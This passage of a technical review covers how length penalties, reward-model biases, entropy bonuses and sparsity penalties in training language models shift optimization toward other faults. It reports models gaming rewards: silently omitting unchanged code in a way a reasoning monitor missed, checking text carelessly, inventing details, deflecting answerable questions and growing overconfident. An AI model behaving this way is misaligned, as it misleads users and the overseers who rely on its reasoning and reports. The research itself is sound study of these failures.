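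The DAPO recipe instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group. In the example above, every token in either wrong answer would then have a weight of 1/5,000. AutoThink and TNT use this version.

Researchers disagree about how much the original bias matters. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with per-response averaging, its wrong answers were much longer than its correct ones. Some of that gap could arise because hard problems lead to long, wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO, where correct and incorrect samples roughly balance, but is more serious in GSPO, a related algorithm in which correct samples dominate the updates and responses keep getting shorter.

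Longer wrong answers are sometimes intended. AutoThink's third stage gives a wrong answer more reward when it is longer than the other wrong answers to the same problem, to encourage a thorough attempt. Tu and colleagues chose this incentive and can adjust it, unlike one that arises by accident.

### More faithful reasoning, less thorough work

Shorter reasoning leaves a monitor less to read. An early experiment in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) suggested that a length penalty also makes reasoning less faithful, but a 2026 study of the side effects of length penalties found the opposite.

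They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics problems, with the reward

$$R = \text{accuracy} \times \big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the response's length relative to the other correct responses to the same problem, measured in standard deviations. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The length included both the reasoning and the answer, so moving text from one to the other did not reduce the penalty.

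The test of faithfulness used 5,000 multiple-choice questions. The model answered each question first normally and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When the model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning cited the hint as a reason. Faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty and the number of training steps. The penalized models were also more likely to admit, when asked afterwards, that the hint had influenced them.

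The two results differ mainly because the studies measured different things. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The later researchers had a language model judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. If a model mentions the professor, writes that it must think independently and then gives the professor's answer, the word search counts its reasoning as faithful but the judge does not. A shorter response has less room for such passing mentions, so the word-search score can fall while the judge's score rises.

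The later researchers confirmed this on Arora and Zanette's own trained models. Using a measure based on mentions, they reproduced the earlier results within the margin of error for all but one model. But the same models became more faithful under the stricter measure as the penalty increased. The rates also varied considerably with the hint's position in the prompt, and the researchers had to try several positions to match the earlier figures.

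The stricter measure is closer to what faithfulness usually means, though a mention could still give a monitor a useful warning. The cause of the improvement is unclear. Responses of some lengths were more faithful even before training, but this explained only about 41 per cent of the increase under the strongest penalty. The result also comes from small models and one kind of test, and the researchers never shortened the reasoning to less than about 15 per cent of its original length.

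The same training made Qwen3-4B less thorough. Its task was to count the errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one misspelled word. The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94 per cent of the time. After training with the penalty, it was right 84 per cent of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once and found nothing. With 100 attempts per model, chance would rarely produce so large a difference. Asking the trained model to work step by step made it check word by word again.

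This is substitution, since the tokens really disappear but errors rise. Accuracy on competition mathematics held steady during training, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the rise in errors. Length penalties in preference training can also produce overconfidence, which is another form of substitution.

The most heavily penalized model also took shortcuts when asked to turn one method of a class into a separate function and return the complete code. It made the change correctly but often stopped before copying the later methods, which needed no edits. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method needed an edit, performance recovered fully. The model therefore omitted only text that the user already had, but the user would still have to put it back. The model's reasoning did not mention the omission, and a language model that read the reasoning could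 not detect the omission.

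## Length penalties and the rise of other faults in preference training

Many tasks, such as giving advice or explaining an idea, have no answer key. To train a model on them, developers usually collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. Reward models often learn to favour long answers, so developers add length penalties both to correct this bias and to save tokens. But no checker tests whether the shorter answers are right, so other faults can increase even as the penalty shortens answers.

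### How a reward model comes to favour length

A reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big)}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Any feature that helps separate preferred answers from rejected ones can therefore raise the score, even if people did not choose the answers because of it.

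*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the role of length in three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes, and RLCD consists of synthetic conversations.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairs the reward model ranked correctly | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
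| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

In the WebGPT data, people chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues measured how confidently the model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. It scored the two answers in most pairs almost equally. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently, people had chosen the longer answer, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually ranked the longer answer higher. Length is easy to learn, so a small imbalance toward longer answers in the data can dominate the scores.

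Reinforcement learning lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 tokens to 230. Improvements among answers of similar length made up only 2 per cent of the total gain in reward. On Stack they made up 53 per cent, so length did not explain all of the gain there.

The team also replaced the reward model with a score based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the original model's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the learned reward. Length alone did not explain this preference, because the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48 per cent of comparisons despite being longer on average. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding and led the model to write more descriptive answers.

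### Early repairs

In these experiments, training with a length penalty did not raise the reward on WebGPT or Stack. On RLCD it shortened the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary training in only 44 per cent of comparisons.

Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones had mixed results. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation with length but left the reward model's accuracy at 52.6 per cent, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only to 0.62. It succeeded on Stack, where answers became shorter than the original model's and the judges preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57 per cent of the time.

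*ODIN* (2024) tried to separate length from quality by using a reward model with two outputs. Training ties one output to length and keeps the other uncorrelated with it, and reinforcement learning uses only the second. The method improved the trade-off between quality and length with two training algorithms. The paper left other kinds of reward hacking to future work. Lamparth and colleagues point out that its evaluation did not track whether other faults grew. They also note that a later attempt to reproduce the method found no advantage, though that attempt did not compare answers of equal length.

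By 2026, some reward models had acquired the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models on school mathematics problems, pairing wrong answers with correct ones that were either concise or padded to more than twice the length. The oldest model favoured padding. Several newer ones penalized it enough to prefer some short wrong answers to long correct ones. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this may have overcorrected it.

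Fein and colleagues also tried removing faults from finished reward models. They estimated a direction $p$ in the model's activations $h$ that stood for a fault such as verbosity, and subtracted that component before the model computed its score:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

This reduced the biases toward length and against expressions of doubt. But it couldn't reduce agreement with users' false suggestions without reducing useful agreement or causing other trade-offs, which suggests that some faults are hard to separate from qualities that people want.

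### Why correcting one fault can move another

Length, confidence and flattery tend to vary together in models' answers, and each partly predicts what people prefer. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this overlap makes reward bias substitution possible, in which optimization can shift to the other two traits when a designer removes the reward for one.

Their simplest mathematical example shows how the correlation matters. Each feature of an answer follows a normal distribution under the reference policy, with a standard deviation of 1, and $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between features $j$ and $k$. The reward gives feature $k$ a weight $c_k$. Under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the best policy moves the average of feature $j$ by

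$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \rho_{jk}\,c_k$$

Let feature 1 be length. Setting its weight to zero changes the average of every feature $j$ by $-\rho_{1j}c_1/\beta$. Suppose $c_1$ is 1, $\beta$ is 4, and longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. Removing the reward for length then shortens answers by 0.25 standard deviations on average and raises confidence by 0.125 standard deviations.

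That change would be the same whatever weight the reward gave to confidence, even zero. Confidence rises in this example because shorter answers were already more confident. Optimization shifts more literally from one feature to another if training continues until the policy reaches a fixed KL divergence. With two uncorrelated features of equal weight, removing the reward for one lets the other move 41 per cent further, because it can use the whole KL budget.

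True quality changes by the same rule. Removing the reward for length lowers quality if the reference policy's longer answers tend to be better, and raises it if they tend to be worse. The same correction can therefore help one model and harm another, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that no one can tell which will happen from any score on a fixed set of texts. They call it bias substitution when another fault changes, in either direction, and true quality does not rise, so the term does not by itself mean that the other fault got worse.

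Image classifiers show a similar effect. They can learn shortcuts, such as a background or a watermark, that predict the label in the training images but not in later use. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that training a classifier against one known shortcut made it rely more on another that nobody had labelled. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this the Whac-a-Mole effect.

The closest parallel to the classifier result is a reward model trained on length-balanced data, which must predict people's choices from something other than length. A length penalty works differently because it changes only the policy and leaves the reward model as it was. The classifier result therefore makes reward bias substitution more plausible, but it cannot show how a penalized language model will behave.

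### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues tested their penalty of $\lambda$ points per hundred tokens on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. GRPO compared groups of four answers to general requests, with each answer capped at 256 tokens. They trained four models with different random seeds for 600 steps at each penalty strength ($\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8). They then asked each model 1,000 open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. Another language model graded the answers. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to check whether the models had lost ability more generally.

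| | Original model | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Stated confidence also predicted correctness less well. The chance that a correct answer had a higher stated probability than a wrong one fell from 0.72 without the penalty to 0.65 at the highest penalty setting.

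Reinforcement learning on a flawed reward might make a model overconfident even without a length penalty, so comparing the penalized models only with the original model could not separate the two causes. The models trained with $\lambda = 0$ had the same reward model, prompts and number of steps but no penalty, and their confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The penalty therefore caused the changes in the penalized models, although this control does not show how.

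Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 15 points, while stated confidence rose by 4. The models became more overconfident mainly because they were wrong more often and did not lower their confidence.

The strength of the penalty seems to matter. At $\lambda = 4$, answers were about as long as the original model's, and the damage was too small to establish with four seeds. At $\lambda = 8$, the penalty made answers shorter than before training and the harm was clear, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment covered only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

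### Whether lost hedges explain the result

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removes the caveats and expressions of doubt that models often add to uncertain answers. A phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about ten tokens, so leaving it out saves about 0.8 points at $\lambda = 8$.

The reward model probably also favoured dropping hedges. It was one of five that Fein and colleagues tested, and all five scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers. Adding the same hedge to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. A model that dropped its hedges could thus receive both a lower penalty and a higher reward.

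Lamparth and colleagues did not test this explanation. They did not report how many hedges the trained models used, or check whether the reward model's preference for confidence had more influence under the penalty. They propose comparing answers to the same prompt, with length held constant, to measure how much stated confidence raises the reward.

Even if the explanation is right, it covers only part of the result, because dropping a caveat can make an answer sound more certain but doesn't make a correct answer wrong. The penalized models may have done less work before answering or declined to answer more often. Lamparth and colleagues consider an increase in refusals unlikely, but they did not measure refusals.

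Other evidence suggests that the models involved may affect which fault grows. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues that applied the same form of penalty to three other models, using a different reward model. The remaining problem was that the models refused requests they should have answered. The study did not compare these refusals with those of an unpenalized model, so it cannot show that the penalty increased them.

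### Shorter answers and flattery

A length penalty might also encourage flattery, because agreeing with someone can take fewer words than explaining why they are wrong. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They kept only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and the post.

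That is roughly 20 words, which would be worth about two points of reward at $\lambda = 8$. But when the researchers used the models' separate one-word verdicts on who was at fault, they found no reliable link with length. The study also only observed existing responses, without training any models. Work on reward models by Beigi and colleagues, which the paper cites, suggests the opposite, since a policy that learned to exploit a preference for long answers also became more flattering.

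The trained models showed no clear sign of the effect. Models trained without a penalty abandoned 58 per cent of their correct answers when a user objected, compared with 65 per cent at $\lambda = 4$ and 60 per cent at $\lambda = 8$, but these differences were not statistically significant. The original model already gave way 65 per cent of the time, which left less room for an increase. Giving way on a fact also differs from endorsing bad behaviour.

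### Reward that quality does not back

Knowing what a reward model scores highly besides quality helps predict which fault will grow. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied this in small Qwen and Llama models. It trained each policy separately against a Qwen reward model and an equally accurate Llama reward model. Two larger reward models supplied a "gold" score as a proxy for true quality.

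They put the scores on a common scale and defined rent, a term from economics, as the training reward minus the gold score. The share of an improvement that the gold score does not back is then

$$1 - \frac{\Delta z_{\mathrm{gold}}}{\Delta z_{\mathrm{proxy}}}$$

where $\Delta z$ is the change in each score during training. If the training reward rises by 2 and the gold score by 1.2, the unbacked share is 40 per cent. After 600 steps it was 41 and 43 per cent for the Qwen policies and 61 and 66 per cent for the Llama policies.

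The gold score levelled off, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak, and Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for keeping the drop this small. Most of the unbacked reward was therefore a false gain rather than a loss of quality. However, the gold score is imperfect, because one of the two models behind it is the Skywork model that Lamparth and colleagues used as their flawed reward and that Fein and colleagues found to be biased against expressions of doubt.

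To find the source of the unbacked reward, the team rewrote answers to remove one feature at a time and scored them again. Formatting accounted for 35 per cent of the unbacked reward for a Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model, 8 per cent for a Llama policy with the same reward model, and at most 4 per cent under the Llama reward model. A separate estimate linked 14 to 30 per cent to length, but this is only a correlation and overlaps with formatting. Together, length and the features the team could remove by rule explained at most about half of the unbacked reward.

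The team looked for the rest in the answers' claims by asking 300 ordinary factual questions and another 300 about studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist.

| Policy and reward model | Correct answers | Questions left unanswered | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen policy, Qwen reward | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen policy, Llama reward | 21% | 67% | 17% |
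| Llama, before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama policy, Qwen reward | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama policy, Llama reward | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained against the Qwen reward model almost always invented details. Those trained against the Llama reward model usually deflected, for example by explaining how to look up the answer. A test that counted only invented details would have shown a large improvement, even though the models were becoming much less useful on questions that had answers.

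These habits mostly followed what each reward model scored highly. Before training, the Qwen reward model scored invented specifics 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty. The Llama reward model did not initially score them higher in the Qwen policy's answers, and by the end of training it scored them lower. However, it initially scored the Llama policy's inventions 0.56 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, and that policy still learned to deflect. Scores on a model's early answers therefore only partly predict what training will produce.

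Sycophancy did not grow, and the policies' tendency to adopt a user's wrong suggestion stayed within nine percentage points of its starting level. Answers that adopted such a suggestion earned about the same training reward as answers that did not, although their gold scores were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. A fault that the reward does not penalize can therefore persist without getting worse, which is a milder result than one would expect from the theorems about omitted costs.

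Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy to grow under a reward model that favours agreement, and such reward models exist. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions that the models could otherwise judge correctly. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases.

Wang and colleagues used a length penalty in one of the comparison runs they included to judge the value of occasional gold-score checks. The coefficient they chose had kept answers close to their original length of 240 tokens in a 150-step pilot, but over 600 steps it shortened them to 152 tokens. Without a penalty, answers reached 424 tokens. Judges preferred the penalized model to the original in 60 per cent of comparisons, and the unpenalized model to the original in 67 per cent, while the unbacked share of the reward rose from 41 to 60 per cent. The team did not report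 the factual tests for the penalized model, so the loss of quality could come from missing content, another fault that grew, or both.

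## Entropy bonuses met with useless randomness

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the policy has tried. If the best answer is never sampled, training reinforces the best of the others, and the policy can settle on something mediocre. To prevent this, designers add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. They want exploration, meaning attempts that differ in ways that could change the outcome, but the bonus rewards all randomness equally. The optimizer can therefore add randomness wherever it loses the least reward, even if nothing useful depends on the choice. With a bonus, a cost shift means that entropy rises without an equal rise in exploration.

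### Actions that differ only in name

In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) placed an agent in the bottom right corner of four connected rooms and gave it 100 steps to reach a goal in the top left. It could move up, left, down or right, but its list of actions contained several copies of "right". They trained it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that maximizes reward plus entropy. As they added copies, the agent stopped reaching the goal.

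With 35 copies of the "move right" action, an agent has 38 actions in total. If it picks evenly among them, its action entropy is 3.64 nats, but it moves right 92 per cent of the time and the entropy of its movements is only 0.36 nats. With a single copy, both figures would be 1.39. An agent that always moves right can still have an action entropy of 3.56 nats by choosing evenly among the 35 copies, although they all produce the same movement.

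As a remedy, Baram and colleagues propose rewarding the entropy of the next state, which stays the same when someone duplicates an action. They train a network to guess which action led from one state to the next, and count actions that lead to the same state as one action. Their agent reached the goal. On simulated robots, the method helped most when rewards were rare and made little difference when they came at every step.

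Rewarding all next-state entropy would create another easy source of randomness, because an agent could collect the bonus by going wherever the environment is noisy. Baram and colleagues exclude entropy caused by environment noise from the bonus. Their measure covers only one step, so it treats two next states as different even if both lead to the same place soon after.

### Units and numbers of options

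Many control problems have continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate. Multiplying a continuous action $X$ by a constant $k$ changes its entropy $h$ by a fixed amount:

$$h(kX) = h(X) + \log |k|$$

Doubling the scale of the action adds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, of entropy per dimension. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, give the example of a robot whose acceleration is converted from metres per second squared to feet per minute squared. The conversion multiplies every acceleration value by about 11,800 and adds 9.4 nats of entropy, though the robot moves as before.

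The optimizer can't change the units, and adding a constant at every step doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes last equally long. But if the agent can affect when an episode ends, a larger bonus per step rewards it for staying longer. Units also matter when a designer sets a target for entropy. SAC's usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, which is −1 for a one-dimensional action. If that action must lie between −0.005 and 0.005, its entropy cannot exceed log 0.01, or about −4.6. The policy can't reach this target, so the algorithm raises the entropy coefficient without limit.

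An optimizer can exploit differences in the number of options. In an example from Mohammadpour and colleagues, two routes earn the same reward, but one passes through a state with $n$ equivalent options. An agent with an entropy bonus takes the other route with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 1 per cent when $n$ is 99. Dividing the entropy in each state by that state's maximum fixes the probability at one third for any $n$. This correction doesn't address redundant actions, so the agent that always moves right would still earn 98 per cent of the maximum.

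### A vocabulary of mostly wrong tokens

Very few of the tokens in a language model's vocabulary make sense at any given point in a text. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average, fewer than five of Qwen2.5-7B's 152,064 tokens had a probability above one in a million. Choosing evenly among five plausible tokens gives 1.6 nats of entropy, compared with 11.9 for choosing evenly among all the tokens.

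Suppose one token is right and earns a point, and the rest earn nothing. An entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference, so the formula for the optimal policy applies. The optimal policy picks a wrong token 0.03 per cent of the time with a coefficient of 0.05 and 87 per cent of the time with a coefficient of 0.1. The safe range of coefficients is lower for a long answer, because the reward comes once and the bonus adds up over every token.

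The coefficient on an entropy bonus is hard to set. Jiang, Li and colleagues note in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that a small coefficient brings little benefit, while a large one makes entropy explode.

Jiang and colleagues studied such an explosion by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. With a coefficient of 0.005, the model's entropy exploded by step 40, while a coefficient of 0.001 caused no explosion. Before training, the model wrote coherent solutions and had high entropy at only a few tokens, such as "To", "Once" and "Then", which often set the direction of the reasoning. Afterwards, its first token was almost equally likely to be anything in the vocabulary, its solutions were largely meaningless, and entropy was high at nearly every position. Jiang and colleagues suggest that one strange token makes the next harder to predict,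 so uncertainty spreads through the answer. This is substitution, because the model received a very large bonus but lost its ability to solve problems.

### How a small leak spoils a long answer

Milder bonuses could do similar damage more slowly. According to Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, a bonus moves a little probability at each step from plausible tokens to invalid ones. If the total leak is $\varepsilon$ per step and a single invalid token ruins the answer, an answer of $T$ tokens survives with probability

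$$(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

| Tokens in the answer | Chance of no invalid token, with a leak of 0.1% per step |
|---|---|
| 32 | 96.8% |
| 512 | 59.9% |
| 2,000 | 13.5% |
| 8,192 | 0.03% |

To keep nine in ten 2,000-token answers clean, the leak would have to stay below about one in 19,000 per step.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of answer length by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with different token limits. On competition mathematics, entropy bonus coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy when the limit was 512 tokens, but every coefficient they tried reduced it at 4,096 tokens and above. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points with a 32-token limit and by 64.1 points, to almost zero, with a 512-token limit.

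The direction of the results fits the formula, but the formula overstates the harm from a mild bonus. With a coefficient of 0.001 and a limit of 8,192 tokens, mathematics accuracy fell only from 57.0 to 56.6 per cent. The leak must have been much smaller than 0.1 per cent, or the model must have recovered from most stray tokens. The tests sampled only from the most likely tokens that made up 70 per cent of the probability, which would exclude nearly all the leaked ones. Any loss in accuracy therefore probably came from the effect of noise on training rather than from stray tokens in the test answers.

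### Narrower bonuses

Several methods keep the bonus but restrict which randomness it rewards. Trust Region Entropy (TRE) measures entropy only among the model's most likely tokens. One version uses the top two, and another, TRE-P, uses the smallest set that holds 99 per cent of the probability.

SIREN, by Jiang and colleagues, also restricts the bonus to likely tokens and applies it only at the positions in each answer where entropy is highest. It replaces the open-ended bonus with a penalty on the squared difference between this entropy and its value at the start of training, so raising entropy above that value brings no extra reward.

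*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) introduces AEnt, which drops the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary from the entropy bonus and adjusts the bonus's coefficient to keep the entropy of the remaining tokens within a set range. Hu and colleagues ran a simpler comparison, changing only whether the bonus covered the whole vocabulary or just the likely tokens.

The table gives accuracy on mathematics tests in per cent. The models and tests differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

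| Method | No bonus | Plain bonus | Narrower bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN, average of five tests | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| TRE-P, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| TRE-P, 7-billion-parameter model | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| AEnt on a Qwen base model, average of six tests | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| AEnt on a distilled reasoning model, average of six tests | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Likely tokens only | 57.9 | 53.2 | 58.1 |

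The last row is the most direct evidence that unlikely tokens cause the harm, but it comes from a single training run per setting and only 30 competition problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. The bonus on likely tokens barely beat no bonus at all, which suggests that excluding unlikely tokens from the bonus is not enough to make it useful.

Each method still leaves room for some useless randomness. AEnt leaves the most, because about 100,000 tokens remain after it drops a third of the vocabulary, and nearly all of them are implausible. The cut lowers the maximum entropy by only 0.4 nats. AEnt's adjustable coefficient is therefore probably important for stability. When Shen fixed the coefficient, entropy rose sharply midway through training and answers grew longer, though scores were similar.

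TRE's result depends on how large the set of plausible tokens is. Widening the set from 99 to 99.9 per cent of the probability lowered Countdown accuracy from 67.0 to 65.7 per cent, which Huang and colleagues attribute to invalid tokens. The two-token version rewards uncertainty even where only one token is right, such as a digit in a sum, and on Countdown the model's average confidence in its top choice fell to about 67 per cent midway through training.

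In SIREN, limiting the amount of entropy mattered at least as much as limiting where it was encouraged. With both restrictions on location but no target for the amount, average accuracy fell to 30.6 per cent, well below training without a bonus, and entropy rose too high even with a coefficient of 0.0001. One likely reason is that the set of likely tokens depends on the model's current probabilities, so the set widens as those probabilities flatten. With the target alone, average accuracy was 43.6 per cent, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 52.3 per cent, compared with 49.2 for the plain bonus and 54.6 for the full method when answers were chosen the same way.

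A related approach adds no bonus and trains only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. In Huang and colleagues' tests on mathematics and Countdown, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.6. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) warns that this kind of training can itself make entropy explode.

### Different words for the same solution

Even a bonus that excludes every invalid token can reward variety that doesn't matter. Choosing evenly between "so" and "therefore" adds 0.69 nats of entropy, the same as choosing evenly between an algebraic and a geometric proof. Ten such choices between synonyms add 6.9 nats without the model trying a new idea. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most exploration methods for language models for this reason, since many different-looking outputs can follow the same strategy.

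SIREN's gains were probably not all of this kind. On most tests, it raised the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct, which synonyms alone would not do. On AIME24, one of the hardest tests, it did slightly worse than some other methods by that measure.

Hu and colleagues tried to produce variety across whole solutions rather than single tokens. During training, they add a random number from a small set, such as 1 to 10, to half the prompts. They reward low entropy when the number is given and, at half the weight, high entropy when it isn't. They want the model to solve the problem confidently in a different way for each number. This method scored 62.1 per cent in the comparison in the table's last row.

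Solutions differed more between numbers than within one, but the objective doesn't directly require this, because a model that gave the same confident solution for every number would also have low entropy. Hu and colleagues did not test the method with a fixed number, so it is unclear how much changing the number contributes. On the weakest of their four models, the method produced the most varied solutions to one set of problems but scored lower than ordinary training.

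Another option is to measure variety in the answers rather than the wording. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, group responses by their final answer and compute the entropy over the groups. Synonyms don't raise this entropy, but a bonus based on it would reward mistakes. Eight equally likely responses with eight different answers would score 2.08 nats even if all were wrong, while eight correct ones would score zero. Cao and colleagues use this measure only to order training problems from easy to hard.

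### When plain bonuses help

The table also shows that a plain bonus with a small coefficient can be harmless or slightly useful. It beat training without a bonus in four of the six rows, though by less than a percentage point each time. Shen's theory gives a reason for such mixed results. A bonus can help training find better solutions, but it also introduces a bias that grows with answer length and the logarithm of vocabulary size, and shrinks when more answers are acceptable. In a simulation with 100,000 actions, a plain bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when one or five were.

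The most favourable evidence comes from *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which tested a bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its level before training. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of a model trained without the bonus, whose entropy collapsed. Fixed coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 also reduced overconfidence, while a negative coefficient increased it.

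Entropy was a poor guide to performance. Across seven tests, its rank correlation with average accuracy during training ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to 0.63 on an instruction-following test. A designer who tracks only entropy therefore can't tell whether the bonus is working.

### Current practice

Entropy bonuses remain common in robotics and games, but standard GRPO and DAPO do not include one. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that studies of language models have found minimal or ambiguous benefits from the bonus. Yang and colleagues cite strong results both with and without it.

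DAPO instead loosens a limit on how much each update can reinforce a token. Many algorithms stop reinforcing a token once its probability has risen 20 per cent above its value when the batch was sampled. A token at 1 per cent can then reach only about 1.2 per cent, while one at 90 per cent can become nearly certain. DAPO raises the limit to 28 per cent, which gives rare tokens more room to grow. Jin and colleagues found that this change alone prevented entropy from collapsing.

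The higher limit affects only tokens in answers that scored better than average, so it doesn't reward randomness itself, though a meaningless token can still benefit if it appears in a correct answer. Jiang and colleagues used the same 28 per cent limit in their main experiments and added SIREN. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on a small budget, Verma (2026) found that raising the limit was not enough and turned to Clip-Cov, which holds back updates on the tokens that reduce entropy most. Clip-Cov's results elsewhere are mixed, and in Jiang and colleagues' comparison it scored 43.0 per cent on average, slightly below the plain bonus.

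## Sparsity, weight and information penalties in learned representations

Penalties on a network's internal values are especially vulnerable to cost shifting, because many different sets of values produce the same output. The best-documented cases come from interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs.

### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers called activations. A single activation rarely has one clear meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model stores far more concepts than the list has entries. Each concept has its own direction in activation space, and the directions can overlap slightly because few concepts occur at once.

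A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few features from a long list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, which is a column of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used 24,576 features for each part of GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries. On average, between 7 and 127 features were active per token, depending on the part of the model.

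Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the strengths:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The penalty is a proxy for the number of active features, which is roughly how many things a person must read to understand what the model represents at that point.

### Dividing the activations by ten

Suppose a feature has strength 5 and its decoder column has length 1, so it adds a vector of length 5 to the reconstruction. If the optimizer divides the feature's encoder weights and bias by ten and multiplies its decoder column by ten, the strength falls to 0.5, but the feature still adds the same vector. Doing this to every feature cuts the L1 penalty tenfold without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features.

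The optimizer can repeat this rescaling to bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ also loses its meaning, since a $\lambda$ of 1 after a hundredfold rescaling has the same effect as a $\lambda$ of 0.01 before it.

Researchers have long known about this loophole. Goroshin and LeCun (2013), in *Saturating Auto-Encoders*, avoided it by resetting the decoder columns to length 1 after every ten updates. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, held every column at exactly length 1 during training.

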